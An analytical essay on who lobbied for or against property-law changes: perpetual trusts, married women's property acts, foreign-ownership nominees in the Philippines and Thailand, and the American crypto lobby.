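Most of the family members who gain from repeal have not been born yet, so they could not have testified for the bills. Even under the old rule, Ruth's trust could have supported Anna, Clara and Clara's children until 2094. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach work through a similar case, in which a grandchild is alive when the trust begins. Repeal first makes a difference for the donor's great-great-grandchildren, who share about 6% of the donor's genes.

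The professionals who administer the wealth led the campaign to repeal the rule against perpetuities, and the trusts' beneficiaries played almost no part in it. Descendants not yet born could not have testified for or against repeal, though some might have wanted to oppose it. A descendant in 2094 who would have owned a share of the money outright under the old rule might receive only income from a perpetual trust, or only what the trustee chose to pay her. She would also share the cost of the trustee's fees with the rest of the family every year.

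The general public had an interest too, since other taxpayers have to make up the tax these trusts avoid. In 2005 the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that closing the loophole would raise $300 million over ten years. That is about ten cents a year for each American, too little to motivate people to lobby, as Olson's theory of large groups would predict. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach doubt that anyone had the data for a reliable estimate. Most of the lost tax would also fall due decades later, so a ten-year estimate probably misses most of it.

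Voters did get a say in Nevada, whose constitution prohibited perpetuities. The legislature passed a law allowing perpetual trusts if voters amended the constitution, but they rejected the amendment in November 2002. By late 2005, Nevada still allowed trusts to last 365 years. One vote does not show what people in other states wanted, but it is a reason not to assume they approved of perpetual trusts just because they didn't object.

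Restoring the rule would be harder than repealing it was. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach doubt that any interest group would lobby for its return, even if Congress closed the tax loophole. Trustees who earn fees from perpetual trusts would have reason to oppose its return.

### Arguments for and against repeal

Defenders of repeal can point out that the old worry about land no longer applies to most trusts. Ruth's bank can sell shares and buy others at any time, so a perpetual trust does not keep any particular asset off the market. The dead founder's control need not be very strong either. A well-drafted trust gives each generation a *power of appointment*, which lets a beneficiary such as Anna decide whether the next generation gets the money outright or in a further trust. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach report that standard forms include these powers, but the law does not require them. They also heard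 from trust lawyers about clients who left the powers out because they wanted permanent control.

Some beneficiaries may also be better off with a trust, for example because they are bad with money or expect a divorce. And the rule never prevented dynasties. The Rockefellers and Du Ponts stayed rich for generations while it was in force. Dukeminier and Krier think only federal taxes could prevent them. That is a reasonable argument for repealing the rule, but a poor one for the tax exemption that prompted the repeal.

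Dukeminier and Krier object to perpetual trusts mainly because nobody can foresee what a family will need in 150 years. Tax law, inflation and the quality of the trustee will all change. American courts have been reluctant to alter a trust against its founder's wishes, even when all the beneficiaries agree, and going to court is expensive. The rule against perpetuities at least guaranteed that these problems would end. Dukeminier and Krier would make it easier for beneficiaries to change or end perpetual trusts. England already lets courts approve changes on behalf of children and people not yet born if the changes would benefit them, which gives unborn descendants a kind of representative.

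Other critics worry more about inequality. In *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, Cronan (2023) compares perpetual trusts with the old arrangements that tied land to one family, and calls the trusts a rapidly growing and "vastly underreported" problem.

Dukeminier and Krier also criticise states for apparently giving up a centuries-old policy with little thought about whether it was still a good one. They accept, though, that the rule might already have been outdated, but too obscure for anyone to bother repealing until the tax gave a powerful group a reason to. In that case, the lobby would have produced a good result by luck.

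Hofri-Winogradow, less willing to rely on luck, argues that lawmakers can identify harmful trust reforms by their history, and should be suspicious of those that began as competition between jurisdictions for clients and funds. The reforms in Delaware and most of the states that followed it began this way. But the same reform can have a different history elsewhere. The Canadian province of Manitoba abolished its rule in 1983, three years before Congress created the tax exemption that the American states were competing over.

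## Married women's property and what men gained from it

The bankers and lawyers who lobbied for perpetual trusts expected to earn fees from them. Nineteenth-century American and English legislators had a less obvious motive for letting married women own property. They were men elected by men, and a husband lost most of the powers his wife gained. Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, call this "a voluntary renunciation of power by men" and ask why men agreed to it.

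The law wronged married women, and their claim to their own property did not depend on whether men profited from recognising it. A refining company or a family trust had no such claim, and the comparison does not show that anything else that cannot own property has one. The case resembles the others only in the incentives of the people who controlled or shared the property and could change the law.

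### Coverture and the ways around it

Under English common law, which most American states inherited, a single woman could own land, make contracts and write a will almost as freely as a man. When she married, she became a *feme covert*, or "covered woman", and her husband took over her legal rights under the doctrine of *coverture*. *Women's rights and development* (Fernández, 2014) quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's summary that "the husband and wife are one person in law". Her money, movable goods and earnings became his. She kept title to her land, but he managed it and took the rent. She could not sue or make a contract in her own name. In return he had to support her, and if he died first she usually had the use of a third of his land for life.

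*The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights* (Geddes and Lueck, 2001) describes some exceptions. Some American colonies exempted sailors' wives, who had to manage on their own while their husbands were at sea. A wife could also run a business in her own name if her husband allowed it. In a 1795 South Carolina case, witnesses testified that Ann Robertson had made large profits this way, and that her husband sometimes borrowed money from her and paid it back.

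Fathers with money could also turn to courts of equity, which existed in some states and softened the rigid rules of the common law. There a family could put property in trust for a daughter if her husband agreed. Trustees held it for her, much as professional trustees later held family fortunes in perpetual trusts. Such a settlement could give her some control over the property and protect it from her husband's creditors. The historian Marylynn Salmon studied 638 settlements made in South Carolina between 1785 and 1830, in which the property was often enslaved people. Geddes and Lueck report that 30% of the husbands called themselves planters and another 22% "gentleman" or "esquire".

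### Mississippi and the husband's creditors

Mississippi passed the first married women's property act in 1839, two years after the Panic of 1837 started a depression. According to Fernández, the early acts, particularly in the South, were mainly meant to protect a wife's property, including slaves, from her husband's creditors.

Suppose a wife brings $5,000 into a marriage, and her husband's business then fails with debts of $8,000. Under coverture the $5,000 is his, so his creditors can take it. If the law treats the money as hers, they cannot, and the family still has something to live on. The husband therefore gains from her ownership too, at his creditors' expense.

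A legislator could vote for this kind of protection without giving wives any power over their husbands. According to Fernandez (2010), an earlier version of the same paper, Mississippi's married women did not control both their property and their earnings until 1871, 32 years after the first act. The men who controlled the property got the relaxation of the law that suited them and were slow to go further.

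Reformers elsewhere kept using the argument about creditors. In a debate on Oregon's act, a Mr Logan said that a wife would let a prudent husband manage her property anyway, and that if he was not prudent, she should keep it to support herself and educate her children.

### The later acts

Maine let married women own separate property in 1844, and New York followed in 1848. Some early acts gave a wife title but no control. Geddes and Lueck use a stricter test, which requires that wives control both their property and their earnings. No state met it in 1840, and 30 of 38 did in 1880. By 1920, all 48 states met it except Florida, Arizona, New Mexico and Louisiana, and Louisiana did not until 1980. England passed its main act in 1870 and expanded it in 1874 and 1882.

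Other family law changed over the same period. From 1839 an English court could give a separated mother custody of children under seven, and from 1857 English couples could get a secular divorce. Most English women got the vote only in 1918, and American women got it nationwide only in 1920. Only four American states had let women vote in state elections before 1900. Male voters and legislators therefore decided nearly all of these reforms.

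### What a husband could gain from his wife's work

Geddes and Lueck's explanation starts from the difficulty of supervising skilled work. A wife who keeps none of what she earns has little reason to learn a trade or work hard at it. Her husband can order her to do simple tasks and check that she has done them, but he cannot easily order her to be a good bookkeeper.

Suppose a wife under coverture earns $100 a year from sewing, all of which belongs to her husband. If she could keep her earnings, she would train as a bookkeeper, earn $300 and put half of it into the household. Her husband would not legally own that $150, but sharing in it may be worth more to him than owning the $100. Similarly, a wife with no claim on the family's wealth has less reason to look after it. As cities grew and skilled work paid better, more husbands would have been worse off under coverture.

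To test this, Geddes and Lueck recorded whether each of 48 states had both kinds of law at each census from 1850 to 1920, which gave 357 usable observations. They compared these records with three measures of economic development: the share of the population in cities of more than 100,000 people, the share of school-age girls in school, and wealth per head. Higher levels of all three were associated with having both laws. Each extra percentage point of population in large cities raised the estimated chance of having both by about one and a half percentage points. That chance was roughly 75% for a state that was average on all three measures, 12% to 20% for a state one standard deviation below average on all three, and close to 100% for a state one standard deviation above.

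They also expected states with equity courts to reform later, since rich families there could already avoid coverture through trusts. The data did not support this, and in some versions of the analysis those states were more likely to have reformed. Rich families' access to trusts apparently did little to delay reform for everyone else.

The weak point of the argument is that few wives had paid jobs. Doepke and Tertilt report that under 5% of married American women did at the end of the century. They also cite a study by Roberts, who found that more women worked in the states without the new laws. A husband could still have gained if his wife took better care of a farm or a shop, but it is hard to believe that growing demand for women's paid work was the main cause of laws passed decades before most wives entered the labour market.

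### Other men's wives

In the account that Doepke and Tertilt give, a man wants no rights for his own wife but has reasons to want them for everybody else's. They set this out as a mathematical model in which a person's welfare is

log(own consumption) + σ × log(spouse's consumption) + δ × log(number of children) + γ × (average welfare of sons and daughters).

The logarithms mean that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. The weight σ is below 1, so people care about their spouse's consumption, but less than about their own. The weight γ is larger for mothers than for fathers. Doepke and Tertilt support this assumption with modern studies in which women who control a household's money spend more of it on children.

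The argument then runs as follows.

1. Under coverture the husband decides everything, and he takes more than half of the household's consumption. With σ at 0.66, the value in the paper's numerical example, he takes about 60%.
2. If the law gives his wife an equal say, they each consume half. Because she puts more weight on the children's welfare, the couple also has fewer children and educates each one more.
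3. Equal sharing costs him something, though he gets part of it back because he cares about her. On the same numbers, he loses as much as he would from a cut of about 2% in the household's total consumption.
4. He gains from the rights of other men's wives. His daughter gets a bigger share in her own marriage, and her children get more schooling than his son-in-law would have chosen.
5. His sons and daughters also marry better-educated people. Parents ignore this benefit when they decide how much to educate their own children, because it goes to other families, so every family educates its children too little. A law that strengthens all wives raises schooling in all families at once.
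6. The gains from education grow as education pays more, and the cost in step 3 stays the same. Above some level of return to education, men vote for reform.

A man who treated his own wife as an equal without a change in the law would lose power in his marriage and get few of the benefits. He needs a law that also binds his sons-in-law and his children's future in-laws, so it makes sense for him to vote for rights that he would not grant his own wife voluntarily.

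In the numerical example, the return to education rises steadily, parents start educating their children in the fourth generation, and men vote for reform in the sixth. Doepke and Tertilt chose these numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. The result also depends on both main assumptions. If fathers and mothers cared equally about their children, a rising return to education would not affect how men voted. If better-educated children brought no benefit to the families they married into, a high return would make men prefer coverture.

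The historical evidence fits the model but also fits other explanations, because many things changed in the nineteenth century and trends in two countries cannot show which of them changed men's votes. American women had almost seven children on average in 1800 and about 3.5 in 1900, while the share of children in primary school rose from under half in 1840 to nearly all. In England, fewer than 10% of children aged five to fourteen were in school in 1850, and about 70% were by the end of the century. Education also came up in the debates. A New York merchant told a House of Commons committee in 1868 that since his state had changed its law, women had become keener to educate their children and sent them "almost universally to school". Among articles in *The Times* that mentioned women's rights, the share that also mentioned education rose from 23% in 1840–1869 to 41% in 1870–1899, although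 Doepke and Tertilt advise taking this count "with a grain of salt".

### Fathers against husbands

In Fernández's model, coverture works like a tax on what a father leaves to a married daughter, because his son-in-law controls the money. Fathers lose more to this tax when they are richer or have fewer children, because each child then inherits more. The model does not need any difference between mothers and fathers or any spillover from education.

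A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a man might change sides. The law lets a husband keep all the household's income except $200 a year, which goes to his wife. A father has one son and one daughter, whose households will be as rich as his own. He measures welfare by the logarithm of consumption. He gives his children's average welfare the same weight as his own and, as in Fernández's main model, gives his wife's welfare no weight. Reform would split every household's income equally between husband and wife.

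| Household income | What he gains as a husband from coverture | What his children lose from it, on average | What he prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.18 | 0.02 | coverture |
| $1,000 | 0.47 | 0.22 | coverture |
| $2,000 | 0.59 | 0.51 | coverture |
| $3,000 | 0.62 | 0.70 | reform |

At $3,000 his daughter would live on $200 while her husband had $2,800, and that gap now matters more to him than his own extra consumption. But between $500 and $1,000, his preference for coverture gets stronger. Fernández's full model has the same feature, so she does not expect every increase in wealth to bring reform closer, although she does expect every fall in fertility to do so.

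She tested the model with the reform dates Geddes and Lueck had collected. Since fathers in the model care about children who live long enough to marry, she measured fertility as the number of white children aged 10 to 19 per white woman aged 20 to 39. The average fell from 1.66 in 1850 to 1.26 in 1920. A state with 0.12 fewer children per woman was about 12 percentage points more likely to have both laws. The link held when she controlled for permanent differences between states. Once she included fertility, wealth no longer had a statistically significant effect, which weakens one of Geddes and Lueck's main results.

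States with French or Spanish legal traditions, which treated property acquired during marriage as joint, reformed later. Fernández had predicted this too. Where the law already treats wives somewhat better, daughters suffer less and fathers have less reason to change it.

Fernández's data also count against Doepke and Tertilt. If men mainly wanted other families to educate their children, they could have made schooling compulsory and kept their power over their wives. Doepke and Tertilt answer that schools and parents' own efforts work best together, so men would want both reforms. States that adopted compulsory schooling early should then also have reformed property law early, but she found no such pattern.

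Fernández does not claim to have shown that falling fertility caused reform, and later work suggests that some of the causation ran the other way. In *Women's Liberation and the Demographic Transition*, Hazan, Weiss and Zoabi (2023) compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders where one state had given wives rights before the other, and found that rights reduced fertility. An article on VoxEU reports that couples who married after the reform had 0.2 fewer children than couples in the same county who married before it, and were more likely to have their children in school. Fernández tried to avoid reverse causation by leaving out children under ten, most of whom would have been born after the reform. This works for the first census after a reform but not for later ones, because a state that reformed in 1870 still counts as reformed in 1900, when everyone aged 10 to 19 was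 born after the law changed.

The effect on schooling supports one part of Doepke and Tertilt's model, since it suggests that wives with more power did educate their children more. It does not show that men foresaw this when they voted.

### Campaigners and changed morals

Historians have paid more attention to the people who demanded rights than to the men who granted them. Elizabeth Cady Stanton in the United States and Caroline Norton in England wrote famous attacks on the legal position of wives. The legal historians Fernández surveys also mention the growing women's movement, the emerging view that wives resembled slaves, a wish to codify the law, and the higher standing of mothers.

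Ideas about children had also changed. The early Puritans had thought children innately wicked and in need of discipline. By the nineteenth century many people thought them innocent and in need of care, and believed mothers were best at providing it. In 1849 the Lord Chancellor, applying the English custody act, held that courts should do what was best for the children, whatever pain it caused a parent at fault. A man who held these beliefs could support a mother's rights without any calculation about his grandchildren.

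Opponents did not talk as if husbands had anything to gain. In 1868 an editorial in *The Times* asked, of a wife with her own property, "what is to prevent her from going where she likes". According to the historian Elizabeth Warbasse, New York's conservatives came to support the state's act once they were convinced that it would benefit their own wives and daughters. Their motive resembles that of the fathers in Fernández's account, but campaigners may have persuaded them that their families would benefit.

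How much organised women contributed to the property acts is uncertain. Geddes and Lueck quote the historian Kay Ellen Thurman, who found "no evidence of an organized women's lobby" behind the acts. Yet Geddes and Lueck's own figures show that reform was more likely the longer a state had had a women's suffrage organisation. This is weaker evidence of the campaigners' influence than it looks, because the measure is negative for the years before a state's organisation existed. A state whose suffragists first organised in 1890 therefore scores higher in 1870 than one whose suffragists organised in 1900, although neither had an organisation at the time. The measure may reflect general sympathy for women's rights. Fernández found that the dates when states gave women the vote did not explain the timing of property reform, but those dates are a poor measure of how hard women had campaigned for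 property rights decades earlier.

### What the state records can separate

The more urban states also tended to be richer, with smaller families and more girls in school, and they may have had more active campaigners. Forty-eight states that each reformed once are too few to separate these influences reliably with statistics. The records do count against explaining reform by wealth alone or by wives' paid employment.

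None of the three studies has data on how individual men voted, although all three rest on what men wanted. A better test would compare legislators' votes on the property acts with their families and debts. If Fernández is right, men with more daughters or smaller families should have voted for reform more often. If protection from creditors was the motive, indebted men should have favoured the early acts. Fernández cites a modern study of this kind by Washington, who found that members of the US Congress in 1997 and 1998 voted more liberally on women's issues if more of their children were girls.

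Men's interests may also have affected whether a law was obeyed and enforced once it had passed. In 1926, Turkey replaced Islamic family law with a code based on Switzerland's, as part of a top-down reform programme. Fertility soon fell and women's position improved in the cities, but little changed in the countryside. Doepke and Tertilt suggest that rural men did not yet benefit from the new rules and so had little reason to obey or enforce them.

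Fathers of daughters and husbands with debts stood to gain from the American and English acts. They did not need to form a lobby, because such men sat in the legislatures and made up much of the electorate. Their wives had the strongest claim to the reform but could not vote for it, and until it passed they had no earnings of their own to spend on a campaign.

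## Foreigners' nominees in the Philippines and Thailand

Unlike fathers and husbands, who could vote to change the law on married women's property, foreigners cannot vote in the Philippines or Thailand. Both countries have restricted foreign ownership for decades, and some foreigners get around the limits by having citizens hold land or company shares for them. These citizens are closer to the fee-earning nominee in the earlier invented example than the Standard Oil trustees were.

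### The Philippine 60-40 rule

The Philippine constitution reserves some kinds of property for citizens and for companies with at least 60% Filipino capital. Gajitos's *Philippine foreign ownership rules updated* lists private land, natural resources and public utilities among the sectors with a 40% cap on foreign ownership. Ordinary laws impose other limits, and a few businesses, such as mass media and private security agencies, remain closed to foreigners altogether.

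Suppose a foreigner wants to control a company that owns a beach resort. He takes 40% of the shares and lends a Filipino the money to buy the other 60%. In a side agreement, the Filipino promises to vote as the foreigner asks, pass on the dividends and sign over the shares on request. The company is registered as majority Filipino-owned, but the foreigner controls it and gets nearly all the profit.

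Filipinos call such a nominee a *dummy*. The National Assembly's *Commonwealth Act No. 108*, known as the Anti-Dummy Law, has punished both the dummy and the foreigner since 1936. The first version set a prison term of two to ten years and also protected rights reserved for Americans, who then ruled the country. In 1947 Congress raised the term to between five and fifteen years and added a fine at least equal to the value of the right that the foreigner obtained. Offenders also forfeit the property, and a court can dissolve the company. If the Filipino had too little wealth to buy his shares, that counts as evidence against him.

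The 1947 amendment also exempts a dummy from punishment and gives him 25% of the fine the government collects if he reports the arrangement and helps convict the others. Suppose the foreigner's land is worth 20 million pesos and he pays his dummy 200,000 pesos a year. The fine would be at least 20 million pesos, so the dummy could earn 5 million, or 25 years' pay, by reporting him. The foreigner therefore needs a dummy with a strong reason not to report him, such as a romantic partner. Congress seems to have anticipated this, because since 1969 the law has treated reserved property in the hands of a foreigner's unmarried partner as initial evidence of a violation. A government that wanted to stop AI systems from using nominees could copy the reward, which would make nominees harder for the backers of AI agents to trust.

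Some foreigners used leases instead of dummies. Gulf News' *Yes, the Philippines now has a 99-year private-land lease framework* describes a 1967 case in which a foreigner's lease had been extended to 99 years, with an option to buy the land and terms that stopped the Filipino owner from selling it to anyone else. The Supreme Court accepted that foreigners may lease land for a reasonable period, but not under a contract that amounts to a disguised sale.

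An Anti-Dummy Board once coordinated enforcement. According to a text from the Supreme Court of the Philippines, its duties included publishing a list of the companies that held reserved rights. There seems to be no public count of convictions, so it is hard to tell how often the government has used these powers.

### Thailand's Foreign Business Act

Until 1972 foreigners could do business in Thailand on the same terms as Thais, according to Saypan (2020), in *Legal Problems Concerning Nominee Arrangements in Relation to Foreign Business*. The government restricted them that year by decree and replaced the decree with a statute in 1999. The Department of Business Development's *Foreign Business Act, B.E. 2542 (1999)* has three lists of restricted businesses:

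- List One is closed to foreigners and includes newspapers, rice farming and land trading.
- List Two needs the cabinet's approval and includes arms production, domestic transport and mining.
- List Three needs a licence and covers businesses in which Thais are "not ready to compete", including construction, restaurants, accounting, law and most other services.

A separate Thai law generally prevents foreigners from owning land. Wong (2026) reports in *Thailand’s Sweeping Billion Baht Crackdown On Foreign Property Nominees* that foreigners who buy land through Thai nominees risk losing it.

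The Act treats a company as foreign if foreigners hold at least half of its capital, but it does not count their votes. Saypan explains how foreigners use this gap. In a company with 1,000 shares, for example, Thais might hold 510 preference shares with one vote for every ten shares, while a foreigner holds 490 ordinary shares with one vote each. The Thais then own 51% of the company, but the foreigner has 490 of the 541 votes, or about 91%. The Council of State, which advises the government on law, has confirmed that companies may issue such shares.

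The arrangement becomes a crime if the Thais are only holding the shares for the foreigner so that he can evade the Act. The nominees and the foreigner can each be imprisoned for up to three years, fined 100,000 to 1 million baht (about $3,000 to $30,000), or both. Prosecutors have to prove what the parties intended, and Saypan found that they rarely tried. The few investigations mostly concerned small firms such as bars and travel companies, while telecommunications and transport attracted less attention.

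There are no reliable figures for what nominees earn. The Nation's *Thailand's DBD steps up nominee crackdown with finance checks* (2026) provides the best evidence that some people act as nominees as a business. Inspectors checked companies in eight provinces and found 2,040 with foreign investors in which a bookkeeper or accounting office also held shares. These 140 bookkeepers and 29 offices held shares in about twelve companies each, on average. Their shares were worth 2.5 billion baht. The Department of Business Development (DBD) said the bookkeepers were either rich investors or nominees.

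### The builders of the Bangkok tower

Thailand's best-documented nominee case came to light after an earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025 brought down an unfinished Bangkok tower meant for the State Audit Office. The collapse killed more than 90 people. One of the builders, China Railway No. 10 (Thailand), belonged to a Chinese state-owned group but had registered as a Thai company.

According to The Thaiger's Thai-language report on the verdict (2026), one Thai held 40.8% of the company's 100 million baht in capital, another held 10.2% and a third had three shares. Its Chinese director, Zhang Chuanling, held 49%. Investigators found that the Thais' jobs and incomes did not fit holdings of this size. They also found more than 2 billion baht in loans from Chinese investors, about twenty times the company's registered capital. A Senate panel had already said that the same three men held shares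 in 11 other firms, and that some of them reportedly held shares in as many as 120 (The Nation, *Senate panel finds 3 suspected nominees of CREC No. 10 hold shares*, 2025).

On 18 November 2026 a Bangkok court convicted the company, Zhang and the three Thais. Zhang was sentenced to three years in prison. The two main nominees, who were also directors, were each sentenced to more than four years and nine months after a reduction for pleading guilty, according to The Thaiger's *Chinese director, Thai nominees jailed in SAO building collapse case*. The court also ordered the company to stop operating and fined it 1 million baht, a tiny sum compared with the tower contract of over 2.1 billion. Zhang and the company had denied the charges, according to The Straits Times' *A Chinese executive is convicted in a case linked to a Bangkok building collapse*. He and the two main nominees are on bail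 pending appeal.

### The campaign of 2025 and 2026

Nobody knows how many Thai companies use nominees. The Nation's *DBD targets 110,000 companies at risk of nominee and shell accounts* (2026) reported that 121,096 companies had some foreign investment, and that in 97% of them foreigners held less than half. One would expect this if the Act influences how people divide up shares, but many of these companies must be real partnerships. These figures also leave out companies whose hidden foreign owner holds no shares. The department suspected 21,459 companies of holding land or property for foreigners.

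Since January 2026 the department has asked for bank statements from Thais who set up companies with foreigners, as proof that they can afford their shares. In October Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul ordered a nationwide operation against land nominees (Thailand Business News, *Thai PM Orders Nationwide Crackdown on Illegal Nominee Land Holdings*, 2026). The table adds figures from The Nation's *Nominee-risk firms fall 75% after tighter checks* (2026) and Rattanarojmongkol's newsletter *Weekly Insight #47* (2026).

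| Period | What the authorities counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | companies referred to the economic crime police | 11 | The Nation |
| January to March 2026 | new companies at high risk of using nominees | 1,373, down from 3,511 a year earlier | The Nation |
| August to October 2026 | new companies at high risk of using nominees | 643, down 77% in a year | Rattanarojmongkol |
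| 12 months to October 2026 | entities referred to 12 agencies | 62,467 | Rattanarojmongkol |
| 12 months to October 2026 | those referred to the Department of Special Investigation | 2,236 | Rattanarojmongkol |
| October 2026 | entities targeted in the land operation | 1,397 | Thailand Business News |

The fall in risky registrations probably overstates the fall in nominees. Some people have bought dormant companies instead of registering new ones, and the department has found foreigners who became Thai citizens and then held the Thai majority stake themselves. In November it labelled 1,932 companies linked to naturalised Thais "high risk". Convictions are still rare. Rattanarojmongkol counts just one that week, in a case prosecutors brought because of the collapsed tower.

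### Philippine exceptions

The Philippines has relaxed its limits several times without repealing the constitutional ones. In 1975 President Ferdinand Marcos issued *Presidential Decree No. 715*, which let foreigners sit on the boards of companies in industries partly reserved for Filipinos, in proportion to their permitted shareholding. Its preamble called this "fair and equitable".

The largest recent change was the 2022 amendment of the Public Service Act. The constitution caps foreign ownership of a "public utility" at 40% but does not define the term. Congress narrowed the statutory definition to exclude telecommunications, shipping and railways (Hufana, 2026, *Marcos allows up to 40% foreign ownership in small retailers*). Foreigners can now own all of a telecommunications company if their own country gives Filipinos the same right, and up to half if it does not. Foreign chambers of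 commerce in Manila publicly supported the amendment, which let their members own more of these businesses.

A law of September 2025 did something similar for land. Foreigners still cannot own it, but those with approved investment projects can now lease it for up to 99 years, up from 75. They can also sell the lease or use it as security for a loan (Hilotin, *Philippines unlocks 99-year land leases for foreigners*). A foreigner who just wants a house to retire to does not qualify, but a foreign factory owner can now get most of what a dummy used to provide without risking prison.

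In April 2026 the current president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., opened small shops to foreign investors, who may hold up to 40%. Hufana reports that he acted on recommendations from the government's planning department. None of these accounts attributes the changes, even in part, to dummies or their lawyers.

Officials mainly wanted foreign investment. Between January and September 2025, the Philippines attracted $5.5 billion and Vietnam $28.5 billion, according to Hilotin's *Philippines: A calculated bet*. That comparison is a weak argument against the ban on land ownership, because Vietnam attracted its factories with long-term rights to use land, not ownership. Hilotin also blames corruption and poor infrastructure for keeping investors away from the Philippines.

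### Thailand loosens and tightens at once

Thailand's Commerce Ministry has been looking for nominees while shortening the list of businesses that need a licence. In May 2026 the cabinet approved in principle removing nine activities from the list, including some telecommunications services, petroleum drilling, and office services that a company provides only to its own group. *Thai Cabinet Advances Draft Amendments To Liberalize Nine Foreign Business Activities* (Rattaphan, 2026) attributes the change to several years of work by the ministry. In August the government published regulations exempting further services, according to Mondaq's *Thailand Opens Certain Services And Other Activities To Foreign Business*. The government had issued four earlier sets of service exemptions since 1999.

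The ministry chose activities that would not hurt Thai firms. In The Nation's *Commerce Ministry details plan to remove nine businesses from foreign licensing list*, the head of the Department of Business Development defended the plan by saying that services within a corporate group do not compete with Thai businesses. He also denied that the plan would open the market freely to foreigners.

Proposals to change the core of the law have been less successful. Saypan wanted a company's voting rights to count when deciding whether it is foreign, which would have closed the main loophole, but six years later the test still depends on share capital. In October 2022 the cabinet approved a plan to relax the land ban by letting foreigners who invested 40 million baht own 1,600 square metres of land for a home, but withdrew it within weeks after a public outcry.

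### What nominees, lawyers and local partners want

Like Yandle's bootleggers, nominees have a reason to want these limits to stay. A Thai who is paid to hold shares for a foreigner loses that income once the foreigner can hold them himself. But there seems to be no public evidence that nominees in either country have lobbied for or against repeal. They could hardly testify to a parliamentary committee about their work without confessing to a crime, so their silence is little evidence of what they want. They could still lobby through a professional body or a friendly politician, which would be hard to detect.

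But nominees are unlikely to want the limits enforced. They do best when the limits are strict enough that foreigners need nominees and enforcement is weak enough that nominees stay out of prison. Thailand had roughly these conditions for many years. Saypan found that foreigners used nominees because the method was simple and cheap, with little risk of prosecution. Foreigners therefore had little need to campaign for repeal, and nominees may have helped to preserve the limits by making them easy to avoid.

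Accountants who act as nominees have mixed interests in repeal. Suppose a bookkeeper earns 20,000 baht a year (an invented figure) for holding shares in each of twelve companies. Repeal would cost her 240,000 baht a year, but she could still keep the companies' books and might gain new foreign clients. It would also let foreign accountants compete with her, because accounting is on List Three. In June 2026 the department planned talks with the lawyers' and accountants' professional bodies about stopping their members from helping foreigners use loopholes. Minutes of those talks would be a good place to look for opposition to the crackdown.

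Law firms have publicly advised foreigners to obey the Act. *Nominee Trap* (2025), by the Bangkok firm Tilleke & Gibbins, warned clients about illegal shareholdings and explained the licensing rules. This advice makes commercial sense, since a firm can charge for a licence application but risks prosecution if it arranges a nominee. Thai lawyers also benefit from List Three, which restricts foreign competitors.

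Saypan, whose article gives an email address at the same firm, argued for changes that would reduce that income. He wanted licence applications to be available in English and simple enough for foreigners to apply without a law firm. He also wanted restrictions only where national safety or interests required them. His article summarises a master's thesis and does not show what the firm wanted, but it is a counterexample to the idea that professionals always defend the rules that bring them work.

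Genuine local partners are probably the limit's strongest defenders. A foreign restaurant chain without a licence needs a Thai majority owner, who can demand a real share of the profits. Thai firms that compete with foreigners also benefit. The Act gives the Thai Chamber of Commerce, the Federation of Thai Industries and the Thai Bankers' Association seats on the commission that reviews the lists every year. They hold three of at most 25 seats, most of which belong to officials, and foreign chambers have none. The three associations can therefore argue their case without first organising a campaign, though they may not oppose relaxing the limit, since some of their members would welcome foreign capital.

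Protected firms resemble Yandle's bootleggers more than nominees do, because the law shuts out the firms' foreign competitors and nominees let them back in. Both groups agree that foreigners should not own the businesses openly, but protected firms have good reason to support prosecuting nominees. Yandle's theory therefore fits the protected firms fairly well, but applying it to nominees remains a plausible guess.

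### Why the limits have lasted

The Philippine limits on foreign ownership of land and public utilities are in the constitution, which Congress can amend only if voters approve the change in a plebiscite. A foreign company that wants to own land outright would have to persuade a majority of voters, most of whom would gain nothing obvious from it. Congress can redefine "public utility" or allow longer leases by ordinary law.

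Thailand has no such obstacle, since parliament can amend the Foreign Business Act and the government can exempt many services by regulation. Its limits on foreign business depend more on public opinion and on the firms they protect. Rattanarojmongkol writes that acting against nominees is the government's easiest way to tell voters it is protecting Thai business, and notes that the campaign intensified shortly before a censure debate in parliament. The tower's collapse added to fears about Chinese companies, money laundering and online scams.

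Some of these fears are reasonable. If a company hides its real owner, officials may not know whom to hold responsible when it launders money or breaks safety rules. But requiring companies to disclose their owners would address this without limiting foreign ownership. Philippine reformers are seeking such a law, according to Open Ownership's *The Philippines moves to introduce primary law on beneficial ownership*. The case for protecting local firms gets harder to defend with time. Thailand has restricted foreign businesses since 1972, and after more than fifty years it is fair to ask when Thai accountants and restaurant owners will be ready to compete. Still, a sudden opening might let large foreign companies buy up businesses whose owners had little chance to prepare.

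Exceptions may have made the remaining limits less likely to be repealed. Telecommunications companies and large manufacturers could afford to lobby, and a country that wants investment has reason to listen to them. Once they have an exemption or a 99-year lease, they have less to gain from full repeal. The foreigners still affected include small restaurant owners and people who want a holiday home. They are scattered and cannot vote, and those who already use nominees have good reason not to draw attention to themselves.

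The Thai crackdown could change this by making evasion riskier. If using nominees becomes too risky, foreigners will have to get a licence, leave or press for a change in the law. So far more of them seem to be choosing licences. The department approved 971 foreign businesses between January and September 2026, 26% more than a year earlier, though it is unclear how many of these would otherwise have used nominees.

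## How cryptocurrency firms and holders became a lobby

Foreigners who own Thai companies through nominees have good reason to stay out of politics, because attention could lead to prison. American cryptocurrency companies also risked penalties, but they operated openly and could campaign in their own names. They have spent roughly half a billion dollars on the past two election cycles, according to CNA's *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, and in 2025 Congress passed the first federal law on one of their main products. Tokens tied to AI agents are also cryptocurrency, so their holders might be able to join this lobby.

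### What the companies stood to lose

Americans could own cryptocurrency throughout this period, so they faced no ownership limit like Thailand's. The dispute was about who could sell tokens, and on what terms. US law generally requires a company that sells a *security*, an investment such as a share, to register it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and tell buyers about the risks. Under President Biden, the SEC argued that many tokens were securities and sued companies that had not registered them. It eventually imposed more than $6 billion in penalties in 98 cases, according to a Georgetown University count cited in CNA's *Crypto blitzes midterms with $176 million to support allies as it prepares* (2026). Executives called this "regulation by enforcement", meaning that the SEC punished companies without first giving them clear rules.

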